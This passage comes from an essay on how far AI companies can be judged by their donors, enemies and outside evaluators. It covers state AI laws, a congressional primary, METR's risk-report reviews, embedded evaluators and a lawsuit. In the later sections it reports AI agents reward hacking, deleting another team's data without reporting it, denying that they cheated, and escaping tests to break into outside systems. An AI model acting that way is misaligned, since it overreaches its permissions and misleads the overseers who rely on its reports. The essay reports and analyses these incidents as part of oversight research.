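Sacks could reply that he was criticising the whole wave of state bills, not SB 53 in particular. He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Sacks then warned that an AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. This objection is stronger than the one about startups, because a queue delays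 a company that is trying to catch up, whereas a disclosure rule mainly gives it more paperwork.

Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation need not end competition, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where computing costs already keep most companies out and a modest extra barrier might matter more.

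### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can profit from a rule that other people support on principle. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of alcohol, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups with one law while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

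In Yandle's example, the Baptists could have been right that closing bars on Sundays was good for people, even though bootleggers made money from it. Similarly, proof that Anthropic gains from SB 53 would be a reason to distrust its account of its motives, but not to reject the law. Unions and parents' groups, which had no AI models to sell, also supported the bill.

Yandle returned to the subject 16 years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, where he argued that self-interested supporters care more about a rule's details than its aim. Bootleggers would not have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted to limit competition, not consumption. His best environmental example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly smoke-cleaning devices, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups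 celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty coal, because power stations now had one less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

He suggested several signs that commercial interests have shaped a rule: it is stricter for newcomers than for established companies, it exempts whatever already exists, or it prescribes a particular technology instead of a result. SB 53 is lighter on small companies, the reverse of the first sign. It requires reports only on new or substantially modified models, but this exempts established companies from very little because they release such models constantly.

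The third clue fits SB 53 somewhat better. The law doesn't require any particular technology, but it does require documents of a kind Anthropic was already publishing. Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, but the legislature found that not all developers were reporting enough. SB 53 therefore probably costs Anthropic less than it costs a large competitor that had published little. If Anthropic was seeking a commercial advantage, the likely losers were other large companies, not the startups Sacks was worried about.

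A company can gain such an advantage and still be sincere. If it pays for careful testing because it thinks testing is important, it will want its competitors to pay for it too, but so will a company that only wants to raise their costs. To tell the two apart, observers need to see how the company responds to rules that would cost it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere company would endorse a bill like SB 53 with probability 0.9, and a self-serving company with the same existing practices would do so with probability 0.6. The endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it would raise an observer's belief that the company is sincere from 50% to 60%. If the bill also required independent audits and carried penalties of $10 million, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.1. An endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of 7 and raise the observer's belief from 50% to 88%.

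Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after legislators had removed the audit requirement. In its announcement, it suggested three ways to build on the law, including requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules, but it did not suggest restoring the audits. This doesn't show that Anthropic opposed audits, and it did ask for more disclosure than it got. But a company risks very little by asking for a stricter law after legislators have settled on a weaker one.

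In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that, without a law, AI companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Less than six months later, it dropped its promise to pause development, partly because competitors would not pause. This reversal makes its argument about competitive pressure more believable. It also shows the limits of the law Anthropic had endorsed, which was already in force but does not stop a developer from publicly withdrawing a promise. In December 2025, Anthropic had become the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

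### Who paid for the fight over Alex Bores

In 2026 state AI laws became an issue in a congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, was running for the 12th district seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to California's SB 53. The legislature passed a version stricter than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed a modified version.

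Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. It opposed the original bill and accepted the modified one, but still made Bores its main target. Its donors include Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

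Public First, run by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, was set up to counter Leading the Future and supported Bores. Carson said Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic contributed $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, separately pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores.

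News reports, including NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), gave different totals for the money spent on Bores's behalf.

| Report | When | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Six days before the vote | More than $10 million from groups that Anthropic partly funds | $7.6 million |
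| NOTUS | After the vote | About $13 million from Public First's network | About $8 million |
| Rogelberg | Three days after the vote | $19 million from all groups favouring AI safety rules | $8 million |

The figures for spending against Bores agree. The other figures differ partly because the groups kept spending until the vote and partly because the reports counted different groups. If Larsen paid the $3.5 million he had pledged, that and the $13 million from Public First's network add up to $16.5 million. Other groups would then account for the remaining $2.5 million or so of Rogelberg's total. Readers can check that breakdown in the committees' itemised filings with the Federal Election Commission, which list each group's spending separately.

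Rogelberg's headline attributes all $27 million to the two companies, which overstates their part. Anthropic had provided $20 million of the $50 million that Carson described, or 40%. If Public First drew on its donors' money in proportion, about $5 million of its $13 million for Bores came from Anthropic, roughly a quarter of all the spending on his side. This is only an estimate, because individual dollars can't be traced through a shared fund, but it is more accurate than attributing the whole $19 million to Anthropic. On the other side, the reports name Brockman and investors in OpenAI as donors to Leading the Future, but not OpenAI itself. Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, are good evidence of his own political goals but weaker evidence of the company's.

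### Attacks as campaign material

Leading the Future opposed Bores over AI regulation, but many of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government immigration contracts. Bores said he had left because of that immigration work. The group itself had money from one of Palantir's founders. Like the California insurers who hid behind other people's causes in 1988, it chose an argument that would appeal to its audience, in this case Democrats, more than its own objection would.

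Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. During a television debate in June, he said he was nothing like the person in the advertisements but was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors". Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. The first called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the next, made by his supporters, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's donors had funded to destroy Bores. This second commercial used an adversary cue aimed at people who already disliked Trump, and the cue was accurate to the extent that Brockman and Lonsdale are major Trump donors.

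Bores's opponents responded by pointing to his allies. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and Nadler's choice for the seat, said in the debate that Bores was telling only half the story, because Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were paying to elect him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, said Bores was caught in a "civil war" between two AI companies. Bores replied that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who did not.

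Anthropic's money can't have bought Bores's support for the RAISE Act, because the legislature passed the bill before Public First was founded. Public First was a response to Leading the Future, which was founded in August 2025. The money could still have made Bores grateful, and a voter had reason to wonder how he would vote on a measure that was good for the public and bad for Anthropic.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

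Lasher won the primary on 23 June. With 94% of scanners reporting, he had 39.04% of the vote, Bores had 35.01%, and Schlossberg was third with 10.79%, according to unofficial results in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher won the general election in November.

Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Izaguirre also thought the spending seemed to have raised Bores's profile more than it damaged him. This is plausible, because few voters know a state legislator's name, and months of advertisements and news stories would have changed that for Bores.

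The attacks didn't necessarily cause Bores's rise from single digits to 35%. Early polls in a crowded race largely measure which names people recognise, and a serious candidate usually gains as voters start paying attention. Bores also had about $19 million of outside help, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Some of this help was a reaction to the attacks. Larsen said he got involved as a direct result of threats to make examples of candidates like Bores. The attacks may therefore have helped Bores by attracting donors, even if they won him no sympathy from voters.

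The best test would compare Bores with a similar candidate whom nobody attacked, but there was no such race. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race that month after campaigning against AI money. His win suggests that opposing the industry doesn't necessarily ruin a candidate. But he differed from Bores in party, state and the office he sought, so his win is weak evidence of how the attacks affected Bores.

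Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so his win over Bores was not a defeat for AI regulation. Carson said before the vote that his group was comfortable with Lasher and that "We win either way." Many voters probably chose on other grounds, such as Lasher's endorsements from Nadler and the governor, or advertising from a super PAC that spent $10 million for him and was backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

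Calvin suggested that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result because it knew it was not responsible. The group might equally have held back because the winner also supported the RAISE Act. Calvin's organisation campaigns for AI safety laws and would like politicians to believe that attacks of this kind fail.

### What voters could learn from the funders

Leading the Future's opposition to Bores met the conditions that made the insurers' position informative in 1988. Its donors understood the AI industry, had an obvious financial interest, and were spending heavily. A voter could reasonably infer from this opposition alone that Bores would push for stricter AI rules than the donors wanted. His sponsorship of the RAISE Act was better evidence of that, though, so voters who already knew about it learned little more from the opposition.

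The attacks also didn't help voters choose between the two leading candidates on AI policy. Leading the Future attacked Bores but not Lasher, although both had supported the RAISE Act. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. If he is right, the group picked Bores because he had led the push for the act, while Lasher had followed. That difference could matter to someone who wanted a representative to write AI laws and not just vote for them. But the attacks were not evidence of Bores's honesty, because a group that wanted to deter other sponsors would have attacked a dishonest sponsor just as readily.

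The spending is some evidence of which policies the donors favor, but it says very little about whether the companies are trustworthy. An honest executive can believe that 50 different state laws would be worse than one federal law. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, and disagrees with Leading the Future mainly about what states should do until one exists. The donations from Brockman and Anthropic are therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI or Anthropic reports its safety tests accurately.

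Anthropic's $20 million contribution was also small for the company, about 0.1% of its annualised revenue in early March. The resulting hostility from the White House may have hurt it more than losing the money, but a company that expected to gain from regulation could have accepted that too. Anthropic would give better evidence of its sincerity by funding a candidate whose proposals would hurt it more than its competitors, such as one who wanted to make AI companies keep their promises to pause.

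Neither network had spent heavily to elect Lasher. On election night, he told the two companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

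## Comparing the cue with direct evidence about the companies

New York's voters could tell from campaign donors what some AI executives wanted from the law, but not whether their companies test models carefully and report the results honestly. In the second half of 2026, outsiders published much more evidence about their testing and reporting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured how often different companies' models cheat, and California took OpenAI to court.

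People who judged Anthropic by its adversaries could reach different conclusions depending on what they thought of Donald Trump or Elon Musk, so the adversary cue gave no single prediction to test against this evidence. Half a dozen companies are also too few to show a correlation between a company's enemies and what inspectors find. But the enemies' complaints can still be compared with the faults that outsiders later found.

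### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, it promised regular risk reports instead. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In that part, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any damage.

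A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is capable of causing it, inclined to cause it and able to get past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable, a 20% chance of being inclined if it is capable, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards if it is both. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04%. If a later model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 4%.

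Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this part in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the example above, they were relying on the 1%. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

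Anthropic's public version left out some examples that led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public version came away with too favourable an impression, and they couldn't have known this until METR told them. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the fuller version and letting it publish this criticism.

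Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they were assessing Anthropic's argument more than the company itself.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risk of AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, and it published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

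Anthropic's most famous enemies had complained about other things. Pentagon officials said it might sabotage its own product, Trump's allies disliked its politics, and Musk accused it of stealing training data. Advocates of a pause came closest to the issue METR addressed, because they objected that Anthropic was building ever more powerful models, and METR's reassurance depends mainly on the models not being very powerful yet. Those advocates had also said more than other critics about Anthropic's conduct as a developer.

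### How often the models cheat

On 1 December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the company puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a limit. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

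The table combines figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
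| Grok 4.7 | Musk's SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single type of task could therefore explain the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but not the gap between either of them and Grok, which cheated in about half of all runs.

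Google's three models have cheating rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a model's behaviour is a poor measure of its maker's honesty. A developer could admit that its model cheats constantly, or lie about the training data of a well-behaved one. The benchmark is better evidence about competence, because a developer whose agents cheat in half of their runs has either failed to notice the problem or failed to fix it. The result would bear on honesty if the developer had claimed that its agents rarely cheat.

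Cawley (2026) raises a further worry in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for it in research Anthropic published in August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Britain's government-run AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to CyberScoop, the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, they called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that developers' training methods were the cause. A model can evidently mislead its user about what it did even if nobody at the company has said anything false.

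The feuds would not have predicted the ranking. Amodei had accused OpenAI of lying, yet OpenAI's model cheated least. Musk had called Anthropic's models evil, but his own company's model cheated about twelve times as often as Anthropic's. The companies Musk attacks may have well-behaved models because they are his main competitors and have the resources to train models well. Google stayed out of the year's loudest quarrels, and its models ranked both near the top and at the bottom.

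### Grades for the companies themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies instead of models. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Musk's xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

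The graders relied largely on what companies had published or told them, so this kind of index rewards disclosure. Disclosure is worth rewarding, but a company can publish an excellent policy and later withdraw it. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause after it had received its grade.

The institute was among the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, and Musk had donated to it in 2015. Someone who relied on that ally cue would have expected the index to favour Musk's company, but the experts graded it well below OpenAI. Readers can also check the indicators behind each grade, which is a better way to find bias than tracing a ten-year-old donation.

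### Judging a company by its promises

An index gives credit for promises, but it takes a longer record to see which ones a company keeps. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, tried to compile such a record in a November 2025 essay, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had led early investors to believe the company would not release models more advanced than its competitors', and that it then released one, Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. He also accused the company of weakening its RSP without plainly saying so, and of lobbying against strong regulation while claiming to support it. He wrote that some of its severance agreements had forbidden departing employees to criticise Anthropic or to reveal that they had agreed not to.

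His evidence varies in strength. Anyone can compare two versions of the RSP, but the charge about Claude 3 Opus depends on people's memories of private conversations with Amodei, and some Anthropic employees said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment. Two investors reportedly also got the impression that Anthropic would hold back, which makes a misunderstanding less likely but does not establish what Amodei said.

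In the comments, one reader, who disclosed that about two thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" meant little unless Samin said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with some ideal. This reader wanted him to measure the company against a stated standard of behaviour, and to ask whether its leaders had deceived people or had changed their minds. Another thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting a company at all, because a company is a collection of people with different influence over different decisions. Someone replied that the company still makes decisions, and either does what it said it would or doesn't.

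An Anthropic employee wrote that some of Samin's evidence came from people who had lied about the company before, and that private information supported a very different conclusion. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The same employee's reply about SB 1047, California's failed AI bill of 2024, is more useful because legislators' records and the company's letters can help test it. The employee said Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could. Part of the discussion concerned Samin's accusations against other people, which could affect how far to rely on his word but not what the documents contain.

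The objection about standards is a good one, but a critic could meet it by listing only dated, public promises and recording whether the company kept each one, changed it with notice or changed it silently. The critic would then do the same for OpenAI, Google and the other developers. By that method, RSP version 3.0 gives Samin mixed support. Three months after his essay, Anthropic gave up a promise under competitive pressure, much as he had led readers to expect. But its leaders announced the change, and he had invited readers to doubt that they would draw attention to promises they dropped.

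*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 exchange in which Amodei answered a similar list. The critic was Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, so he was unlikely to be siding with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Calvin listed nine things that troubled him, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a leaked draft bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei replied with sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and he conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

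Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal in Amodei's examples, but thinks other considerations forced its decision in several of them. A longer list would not settle the matter for either man, because most of the items, such as buying many chips, have little to do with honesty.

One of Calvin's items does concern honesty. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. To its credit, Anthropic publicly corrected the letter, but the account it first gave legislators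 was more favourable to the company.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

The same incidents show that outside scrutiny can help even before an outsider finds anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered this in August only because it was assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

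Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

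OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR at Anthropic, new terms | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal version of the risk report | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
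| Who publishes | METR | METR | Each assessor, independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part | Anthropic can redact some sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic could veto publication | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

These terms are a rough guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much deeper access for a study the following month, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason to redact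 a study of how fast Anthropic is progressing, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken the unredacted evidence for all of the evidence.

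More access won't help much if nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about auditing AI companies as if the science were more advanced than it is. For example, companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. METR has to rely on its judgement because it lacks the settled rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other people can judge it too.

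### Evaluators have friends and funders too

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of the companies' employees. METR refuses the companies' money but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes a $10 million grant from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

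These ally cues deserve the same treatment as adversary cues, and they give a reason to suspect source bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a friendly evaluator criticises 5% of sound risk reports and 40% of unsound ones, and approves the rest. Its approval is about 1.6 times as likely for a sound report as for an unsound one, so it raises belief that a report is sound only from 50% to 61%. Its criticism is 8 times as likely for an unsound report, so it raises belief that the report is unsound from 50% to 89%. A reader who accepts everything Gyges writes about METR's friendships should therefore give less weight to METR's view that the risk was low, but should take its criticism, "far from adequate", very seriously.

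This defence of METR has a gap. An evaluator that wanted to please a company might criticise its methods in order to look independent, and still give it the verdict it needed. METR has agreed more than once that the risk was low. Knowing its friends better would not show whether it was right, and neither would knowing its enemies. What would help is for evaluators with other funders to repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, made a related point to reporters when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has an interest too.)

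Gray Swan's tracker meets only part of this standard. It publishes its methods, results and a policy on its independence, but it keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests exactly, though they can build similar ones and see whether Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash still do badly.

Better disclosure would not answer two of Gyges's objections, which concern METR's size and lack of legal power rather than friendship. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank supervisor is so misleading that it amounts to a malicious lie. The difference in legal power is real, but Amodei made the proposal in a public essay where anyone could see that the arrangement was voluntary,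 so the weak analogy is not enough evidence of malice.

### An adversary that has to prove its case

California has legal power that METR lacks. It sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

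California's officials may have political reasons to sue an unpopular company, just as Trump's officials had political reasons to punish Anthropic. But California has made a specific allegation in court, where OpenAI can answer it. The state will have to show what OpenAI knew about its agents before July and which precautions it could have taken. It can demand internal documents, as Musk's lawyers did. If those documents show that engineers warned of such an escape and managers ignored them, they will be direct evidence about OpenAI's competence, and perhaps about its honesty if it told outsiders something different.

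Until then, the lawsuit adds little to what METR had already published. It could end without an answer, as Musk's case did, or in a settlement that lets the company pay without admitting anything.

Legislators can get at the facts more quickly by hearing testimony. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on the Hugging Face break-in before a Senate subcommittee. The written version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), also covers patterns across the industry. A hearing on a single company's failure can easily leave the impression that its competitors are safe, when several of them had similar incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot exercise that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assessed the risk from AI agents inside all four companies during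 the same weeks in which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out.

### Three ways the cue could distort oversight

If the people who oversee AI companies also judge them by their enemies, their oversight could go wrong in at least three ways. None has been shown to happen, but each would leave evidence that researchers could look for.

A legislator who admires Anthropic for defying Trump might accept weaker evidence from it than from OpenAI. Both companies' models broke into outside systems, so researchers could compare what the same legislators asked each company to hand over. But the incidents differed in scale, which might justify tougher questions for OpenAI. To avoid this problem, researchers could give legislative aides the same fictional incident report, with Anthropic's name on half the copies and OpenAI's on the other half, and ask which documents they would demand. If aides who sided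 with Anthropic against the Pentagon asked for less from Anthropic than from OpenAI, and other aides did not, that would suggest favouritism. If both groups asked the same of each company, that would be evidence against it.

Officials may ignore an accurate accusation because a competitor or a political opponent made it. To test this, researchers could collect accusations that documents, courts or evaluators later confirmed, and measure how long officials took to investigate each one. They would need to compare accusations that were equally serious and equally well supported, since critics with a poor record may deserve a slower response. Longer delays for charges from unpopular accusers would confirm the bias, while similar delays would refute it, at least for charges that eventually came to light. The study would probably understate the problem because it would miss charges that everyone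 ignored.

The difference in coverage between Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and its change to the RSP in the same week of February 2026 can't isolate the effect of having a famous opponent, because the quarrel also had immediate consequences for the government and its contractors. A better comparison would use only changes to companies' safety policies. Researchers could have experts rate each change's importance without seeing any news coverage, then count the articles and the questions at hearings that followed. If changes that a well-known politician or executive had attacked got much more attention than equally important ones that nobody famous had noticed, feuds would be influencing oversight. If attention followed the experts' ratings instead, the difference in coverage that week probably reflected what was at stake.
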